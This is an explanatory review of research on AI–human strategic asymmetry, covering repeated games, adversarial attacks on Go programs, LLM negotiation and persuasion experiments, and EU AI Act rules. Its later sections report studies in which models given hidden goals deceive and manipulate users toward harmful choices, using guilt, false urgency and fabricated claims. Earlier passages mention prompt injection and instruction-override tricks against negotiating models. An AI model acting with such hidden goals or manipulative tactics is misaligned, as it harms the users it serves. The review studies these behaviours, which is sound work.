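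In simple situations, a language model can be easier to predict than a person. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got 0. The game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted five rounds on average.

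GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, rarely defected first, and played most like tit-for-tat. Against exact tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns an average of 150 points per game, and one who always defects earns 105. Yet people who couldn't chat with the model cooperated in only 49% of rounds, so many of them probably lost points because they misjudged how it would play. A single chat before each game raised cooperation to 84%.

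An accurate model of this opponent would have led people to cooperate with it rather than try to exploit it. People would also have benefited from knowing whether its behaviour could change. When players could chat before every round, 40% of those facing the AI used a strategy closest to unconditional cooperation, compared with 15% of those facing another person. Unconditional cooperation works well against GPT-5.2 as it played here, but it would work badly against an opponent like Dezfouli and colleagues' MAX adversary, which was generous until people trusted it.

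### Learning a system's aims by using it

A system's aims are harder to discover than its habits, because different aims can produce the same behaviour for a long time. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, prove that in some games a player who doesn't know the other's payoffs can't make up for this through play, however long the game lasts.

The model has two players who repeat the same game. Both know which games it might be and how likely each one is. The informed player knows which game they are in, while the other has at most a hint that is sometimes wrong. Each player chooses a learning algorithm for the whole interaction to get the highest long-run average payoff. The result covers only pairs of algorithms in equilibrium, where neither player could gain by switching. Earlier work reached more hopeful conclusions by assuming the informed player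 responds to each move without planning ahead.

A simplified example with invented payoffs shows the idea behind the proof. In each round, a shopping assistant does either a quick search or a thorough one, and the shopper either accepts the first offer or insists on a better one. Thorough searches reduce the assistant's payoff by either a large or a small amount, with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which.

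| Search | Shopper's choice | Shopper's payoff | Assistant's payoff if thorough searches are expensive | Assistant's payoff if they are cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick | Insist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thorough | Accept | 1 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Thorough | Insist | 2 | −10 | 0.1 |

If thorough searches take the assistant too much effort, it will never do one, so the shopper should accept and earn 1. If they take little effort, she should insist, because the assistant then does better by searching thoroughly and she earns 2. These are her Stackelberg values in the two cases, and a shopper who knew which case she was in would average 1.5.

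But the assistant earns most when she accepts after a quick search. If thorough searches take it little effort, it can keep doing quick ones, just as it would if thorough ones took a lot. Her payoffs don't reveal this, because a quick search is worth the same to her in both cases. If she gives up and accepts, she earns 1. If she insists forever, she earns 2 from an assistant that needs little effort for thorough searches and 0 from one that needs a lot. That also averages 1, and no equilibrium gives her 1.5.

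Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the informed player can always get her Stackelberg value in some equilibrium. They also construct games in which no equilibrium gives the other player hers, even if her hint is almost always right. In some equilibria, the other player eventually learns which game she is in but can't profit from it, because her opponent would have hidden it if she were going to use it against them. She can get her Stackelberg value if she has a separate source of information that becomes more accurate over time and doesn't depend on her opponent's behaviour.

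This suggests that a user's experience with an AI system may be a poor guide to its aims exactly when those aims conflict with hers. An audit or a journalist's investigation could help her more than years of use, because the system can't keep the findings from her by changing how it treats her.

However, the theorem assumes that the informed player knows more than most AI systems do. It knows the user's payoffs as well as its own, and plans around how she learns. Real systems often know little about a particular person's preferences. When neither player is fully informed, the one who starts with less information can end up ahead. In one example, the less informed player can choose an action that pays her between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other. After one round, she knows from her payoff which game she is in. The other player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it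 can't tell them apart that way.

### Cases where people had the advantage

Early learning programs learned too slowly to influence how people played. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, ran eight algorithms against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. Five did no better than random play for well over the first 100 rounds, and many such algorithms needed thousands of rounds to learn. Few people will play more than about 100 rounds, so the interaction would end before these programs had learned anything useful.

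The researchers then had 58 people, nearly all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, play four games of at least 50 rounds each. The participants didn't know whether they were playing a person or a program. They did better overall than an older type of reinforcement learning program. But a newer program, S++, did about as well against people as people did against each other. When the opponent was a program, S++ did better than people did. S++ learned quickly because its designers had given it a set of ready-made strategies, and it only had to find out which of them suited its opponent. People's ability to learn from a few rounds gave them an advantage over programs that started with nothing built in, but designers could largely remove that advantage by building in good inductive biases.

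People have also beaten programs far stronger than themselves. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go much better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, describes how researchers trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. In its most successful method, which the paper calls a cyclic attack, the second program lets KataGo form a closed ring of stones and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

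KataGo could still lose to the second program when given enough computation for ten million steps of search per move. KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made attacks harder but did not prevent them. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the network from December 2023. The developers also added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the network from May 2024. The new attacks used rings with different shapes inside them, which a human player would have handled correctly.

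A person won these games by using a weakness that a program had found while practising against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. So computation can also help the weaker party. The attack kept working because KataGo's policy stayed the same between games, which gave Pelrine time to study it. A system that changed its policy after each loss would have been much harder to exploit.

Language models that negotiate have had cruder weaknesses. When people haggled with models over a used car, some got the model to agree to any price they wanted. They used known tricks for overriding its instructions, or exploited its weak reasoning by giving it misleading context or holding it to something it had said earlier. Others did not find these weaknesses and could not even get a price close to the car's estimated value.

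*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several small OpenAI models in negotiations where the seller's minimum price was $225,000. People settled at about $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Two of the models tended to settle at $225,000 whether they were buying or selling. Models playing the seller often revealed this minimum, despite instructions not to. A buyer who knew this could have saved about $5,000 by asking the right questions.

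These were small models, and companies can now use much stronger ones. A company can also keep its lowest price out of the model's prompt and have ordinary software check each offer. People who learn to exploit one version may have to start again with the next, while a company that learns how people haggle can use that knowledge for years.

### Copying, testing and sharing

People who study an AI system can copy it, test it, and return it to exactly the state it was in before. This let Jain and colleagues compare the same model's answers with and without a student's conversations. An AI system cannot study a person this way, because nobody can erase her memory of one conversation to see how she would have responded to another.

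Researchers can also study the internal workings of a system whose parameters are available. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) contrast this approach with observing what systems do in realistic situations, and argue that both are necessary. Tracing a behaviour to particular components becomes harder as models grow more complex. A finished product's behaviour also depends on its memory, its tools and the people who use it, none of which appear in the model's parameters.

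Users can make up for much of what each of them lacks by sharing results. The student would need almost eleven years to detect a one-point change in how the maths program responds to her, but 4,000 students who pooled their records would have enough trials in a day. They would still have to vary their behaviour in a planned way, and the result would be an average, which might not describe any of them if the program treated each student differently.

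*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. According to MIT Sloan, participants could first test their instructions in practice negotiations over a used lamp and revise them as they liked. Some successful techniques, such as prompt injection, would make little sense against a human. Prompt injection means writing a message so that the other side's model treats part of it as an instruction. When practice is easy and has no lasting consequences, people can search for weaknesses much as developers search for tactics with a surrogate.

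An ordinary user rarely has such an opportunity. The company decides who may test its system, and can replace the version that people have studied. It may also personalise the system so heavily that a researcher can learn little from a test account about how the system behaves for anyone else. Even when someone finds a weakness or a hidden tactic, other users benefit only if they hear about it and believe it. The comparison in the first premise may therefore have a different result for a lone user than for a well-equipped research group.

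### Sending an agent of one's own

People can also delegate a negotiation to an AI agent, which doesn't get tired and can compare many more offers than a person can. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded 69 employees' belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then posted the items, haggled and closed the deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose trades the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

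Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, differences of 12 to 13% of the average price of $20.05. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

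The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, just as people at a disadvantage in the lunar-lander experiment were unaware of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

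Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for what people had asked for in the interview. So in this market, having the stronger model mattered more than giving clever instructions. But the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues. A company that deals with strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

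*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users with less capable agents lose money to users with stronger ones. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker agents acting as sellers made up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equal agents. It also describes a buyer with a $500 budget for a phone who ended up paying $900, because the agent treated a small discount from the usual $1,000 as a success.

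Delegation therefore replaces the asymmetry between the person and the system with any asymmetry between the two agents. This helps a person whose agent is about as good as the company's, which is possible when both can buy access to the same models. But the company may be able to pay for a stronger model, train it on millions of past negotiations and give it more time to search.

A person's own agent also needs information about what she wants. In Anthropic's experiment, the interviews took less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. She may also be unable to tell whether the agent is serving her well. If the agent's supplier earns a commission from sellers, she is in the same position as the shopper in the earlier example, who could not learn her assistant's objectives by using it.

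### Rules that protect the less capable party

Another remedy is to set the rules of an interaction in advance, so that the weaker party can do reasonably well without understanding the stronger one. *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) works out the best such rules for a simple kind of persuasion.

Suppose a buyer has to decide whether a product is good. The seller knows the answer but wants her to say yes either way. He can keep supplying test results or stop, but he can't fake or hide them. The buyer can't remember all the results. She has only a few memory states, such as "undecided" and "leaning towards no", and a rule for how each result moves her between them.

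If the buyer keeps listening until she is convinced, the seller can always get a yes, because even a bad product sometimes passes a test and he can continue until a lucky series of results convinces her. Liu and Miao prove that she can do as well as possible with a rule under which both yes and no are final, and the answer is no if the seller stops before she reaches either. He then has no reason to stop early, because continuing gives him some chance of a yes. After a final no, further results can't help him.

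Protecting herself against a biased seller uses up exactly one of the buyer's memory states, so she can do as well as she could with neutral evidence and one state fewer. The table gives the formula's results for a case where good and bad products are equally common and each test is right 70% of the time. With four or more states and a biased seller, she can get as close as she likes to the figure shown but never reach it.

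| Memory states | Correct decisions with a biased seller | Correct decisions with neutral evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | 93% | 97% |

The loss is large for a buyer with very little memory, but it shrinks quickly as memory grows. The rule works even if the seller knows it and can see how close the buyer is to a decision. Like a learner with no swap regret, the buyer is protected by how she handles information and doesn't need to predict what the seller will do.

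A buyer's final decision may be wrong, and the rule makes her ignore any evidence that could correct it. The best rules for buyers with four or more states also include some randomness, which makes them hesitate just before they decide. Two buyers who follow the same rule and see the same results can therefore reach opposite decisions, and neither will reconsider.

The assumption that evidence is not faked is hard to satisfy with AI systems. Wei and colleagues' simulated prosecutor learned to invent more claims, and no rule for weighing test results will help if the results are false. Somebody has to specify and check the tests, as the American drug regulator does when it sets guidelines for a manufacturer's experiments. A regulator could hardly do this for every sentence in a private conversation. Legal bans on manipulation have a similar problem, because a court cannot punish manipulation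 that nobody has detected.

The rule protects the buyer by making "no" the answer when the seller stops, so she also has to know what he wants. That is easy when he is selling a car, but if she doesn't know the aims of a general-purpose assistant, she can't tell which answer should be the default.

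## Whether the advantage shows when AI systems talk to people

In the laboratory choice tasks, the adversaries controlled every reward people received. In a conversation, an AI system controls only what it writes, and the person can disagree, ask questions or leave. Researchers can measure whether the system still has an advantage by comparing what people believe or do after different conversations.

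### AI systems against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading AI models with people who persuade others in competitions or for a living. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject instead.

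| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 points |
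| AI systems | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best. All the groups except the random crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet none of the 275 crowd workers and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI systems' average. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person.

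The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. They raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. People might be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

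The format suited the AI systems. Everyone had to type, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their partner's message. Canvassers probably can't use some of their skills when nobody can see or hear them. All the persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

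Most of the persuasive effect faded within ten months. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither kind of persuader still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

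An earlier study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found too little evidence to say that language models and people differ in persuasiveness overall. This need not contradict the newer result, because an average over many kinds of study can hide conditions that favour one side. The 2026 experiments combined several conditions that probably favour AI, including long replies and instructions to use facts.

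### Fast writing and many claims

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made some of the AI systems write replies about as short and as slow as the debaters', the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in effect.

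The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so it can't show which mattered most. But the number of claims was also linked to persuasion in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 76,977 people. Each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. Larger models and training for persuasion helped too (see the section on computation), and the changes that helped most also tended to increase the number of claims. Two techniques from persuasion research did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. Both seem to need more understanding of the listener than reciting facts does.

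The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one large Llama model to fabricate information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

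Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. Nobody can check claims that fast while keeping up a conversation, so the person does compute less than the system, which is consistent with the second premise. But the premise also includes a search for tactics that no human would think of, and these results don't require one, because the AI systems used a familiar tactic, citing evidence, much faster than people could.

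The restricted AI systems kept everything they had learned about people in training, but they only matched the coached debaters. If they had a better general model of people than the debaters did, it gave them no visible advantage. Matching such well-prepared experts is still a considerable achievement, and a company can run thousands of these conversations at once.

### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

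In those experiments, researchers instructed the AI systems to argue openly for a position. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when the model hides its goal. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

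A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. For half of this group, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the rest, it was told not to deceive them or invent information.

The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way changed sides. The percentages follow from the study's counts and odds ratios.

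| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model talking to people had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it did not. However, the three-point difference in how many people changed sides was not statistically significant.

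Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of the AI on four outcomes in each of the three subjects. The manipulative version did significantly better on three of the twelve. It made people more committed to an investment they already favoured, and it did better on both measures of belief about supplements. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the model used more of them when discussing supplements.

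Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since participants showed less change in conversations that used them. They showed more change in conversations that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the participant. These are only correlations, and the model might have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the judging model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with ordinary people on only 57% of borderline ones.

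Changes in belief did not always lead to action. In the investment study, 52% of those who read cards put some of a small bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that talked to the AI. The AI had no significant effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a supplement or donated it to a political cause. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. For example, Indian participants were less likely to become more committed to the supplement they already preferred, but more likely to give up money for one. A surrogate trained on users in one country could therefore make wrong predictions about users in another.

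Cards are a weak comparison for a conversation, which is longer and lets people get answers to their questions. The study also measured beliefs only immediately afterwards. It shows that a model with a hidden goal can change people's beliefs more than a few short texts can, at least on policy and investment, but it doesn't compare the model with a human who has the same goal.

#### Harmful advice from a friendly assistant

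In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants discussed hypothetical decisions with one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help the user. The second was manipulative and had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

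Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug. Others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option.

| Decision | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of strategies |
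|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the simpler manipulative one. With either set of figures, a hidden goal greatly increased harmful choices, and the list of strategies did not increase them further. The list may have made the influence easier to spot. Among people who discussed products with the strategic assistant, 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the simpler one. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did so with either assistant. Most participants rated both manipulative assistants as helpful.

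Participants had nothing to lose from their decisions. The products had no brand names or history, and someone choosing between four unfamiliar fitness trackers has little to rely on except the assistant's advice. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, who might have been easier to harm. The researchers didn't check whether the changes lasted.

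Both studies support treating the system's goal as a separate premise. The same AI model helped people or misled them depending on a few lines of instructions, and elaborate tactics usually made little further difference. But neither study shows that the system needed a better model of the person than the person had of it. The person may just have wrongly assumed that an assistant was on their side, and a crude system could exploit that mistake too.

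### How much it helps to know the person

If AI systems got much of their influence from detailed models of individuals, they should persuade people better when given information about them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways in the 2025 experiments. They put the participant's initial rating and her written reasons for it in the model's prompt. They also fine-tuned models on successful conversations labelled with these answers and nine facts such as age, gender and party. Finally, they gave the same data to the reward model that chose between candidate replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, which required no personal data, added 2.3 points.

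The personal data could plausibly have helped. Li, Mo and colleagues had found that a person's comments on a topic predicted her views on it much better than demographic facts did, and here the model had the person's own reasons on the issue under discussion. But the models without personal data could still read everything she wrote during the conversation. The small gain shows that information collected beforehand adds little to what a model can learn from the conversation itself.

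Adapting during the conversation may matter more. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. Some of this gain may come from answering the person's particular objections, and some from having room for more claims. The benefit of conversation is disputed, however. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which neither customised messages nor longer dialogues worked better than one basic argument.

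#### Studies that found more

The best-known result in favour of personalisation comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues, who had people debate GPT-4 or another person. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites their finding that GPT-4 became significantly more effective when it had demographic information about its opponent. With that information, it had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing the opponent's agreement than a human debater did. This figure includes any general advantage GPT-4 has over human debaters as well as the benefit of the data. Measuring the benefit of personalisation alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data.

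Hause Lin and colleagues ran four experiments on political conversations. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), everyone in the first three received personalised answers, and a subsequent analysis suggested a large effect, with personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group who did not receive personalised answers, and the paper counts its result among the failures of personalisation. The apparent effect in the first three may have come from other differences between conversations with more and less visible personalisation, such as how much the participant had chosen to say.

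Results on donations are also mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written for the recipient's demographic group raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. Tailoring a message to a wrong guess about the recipient can thus be worse than not tailoring it, and the models discussed in earlier sections often guessed wrong about people. A system that is unsure who it is talking to may do better with a generic message.

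*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other experiments on charitable giving that varied how emotional a chatbot's language was and the personality it expressed. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. A company that tunes a chatbot to earn users' trust can't assume that they will do what it wants.

*Personalized to Persuade* suggests that the studies disagree partly because they personalise in different ways, some using stated political preferences and others using age or gender. The subject probably matters too, because the main arguments for or against a tax are much the same for everybody, whereas a good offer on a phone depends on what the buyer can afford. A small effect of personalisation in political debates is therefore weak evidence about its effect on sales.

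An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data raised the effect by 20 points among 2% of participants and left it unchanged for the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that this happened in the political conversations, but an average across tens of thousands of people can't rule it out.

### What one conversation cannot show

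In most of these experiments, the system and the person had only one conversation, or a few on separate subjects. The system never learned how the person had responded to its earlier attempts, and the person had little chance to learn how the system behaved. The argument about weaker learners, however, concerns two parties that adapt to each other over time, so its supporters can fairly reply that a short study gives a detailed model of a person little chance to be useful.

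A system that talks to someone every day could notice which kinds of argument they dismiss and when they are easily discouraged. It could also wait for a good moment, which a persuader can't do in 14 minutes. But the advantage might not grow steadily. As earlier sections describe, interviews about one topic did little to predict a person's views on another, and facts about people go out of date. If detailed models of individuals matter, the benefit of personalisation should be larger in the twentieth conversation than in the first. The experiments above did not measure this.

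The follow-ups allow a rough estimate of how the effects of repeated conversations might add up. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If each monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect lasted until the next, the total after each conversation would be 10, 14, 15.6 and so on, never exceeding 16.7. If the conversations stopped, nearly all of the effect would be gone within a few months.

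But that rule makes the effect fade too quickly. It would leave about 0.01% of the effect after ten months, whereas the 2026 follow-up found about 14% remaining after five to ten months. If 14% of each conversation's effect were permanent, a year of monthly conversations would produce a lasting effect of 17 points. Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, but it would probably work less well because the person has heard the arguments before and has less room to change.

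People's own learning could weaken or strengthen the AI system's advantage. The teams that Musaffar and colleagues studied learned to distrust an assistant after it lost them points, but people rarely get such quick feedback on a political claim. Someone who finds an assistant reliable for recipes and tax forms may also come to trust it on matters she can't check. In the emotional decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, people became slightly more likely to switch to harmful options from one scenario to the next, but this trend covered only three scenarios and was not statistically significant.

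Outside an experiment, a persuader also has to get people to listen. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that conversations of about 14 minutes are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. However, people do start long conversations with assistants and companion chatbots on their own. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need testing.

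### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans two practices that resemble harmful steering: using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting vulnerabilities that come from someone's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. The bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

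Each ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For manipulative techniques, the system must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect, so the bans seem to cover systems that learn to manipulate people during training without anyone intending it.

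Article 5's requirement of significant harm excludes much of what the experiments measured. A chatbot that appeals to guilt in a third of its replies doesn't break the rule if nobody is likely to suffer significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, treat manipulation as a harm in itself, because it bypasses a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. They also warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. An assistant that persuades a million people to buy fitness trackers slightly over their budgets would cost them a great deal in total, though each person would lose little. An assistant that steers someone to a weight-loss drug with no reliable reviews would be a much clearer case of significant harm.

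Article 5 also lists few vulnerabilities. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices with the assistants, but low self-esteem is not on the list. A system that exploited it could be covered only by the ban on manipulative techniques. Persuasion through the number of claims may fall under neither ban. Deliberately false claims could count as deceptive, but rapid argument from mostly accurate evidence is hard to call manipulation, even though it gave the AI systems most of their measured lead.

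The condition that a person would not otherwise have made the decision is also difficult to prove for an individual. Researchers can show it for a group by comparing them with a control group of similar people who were not manipulated, but there is no such comparison for a single user who bought the wrong drug. The best evidence might be the company's own experiments comparing how different versions of its assistant affected what people bought.
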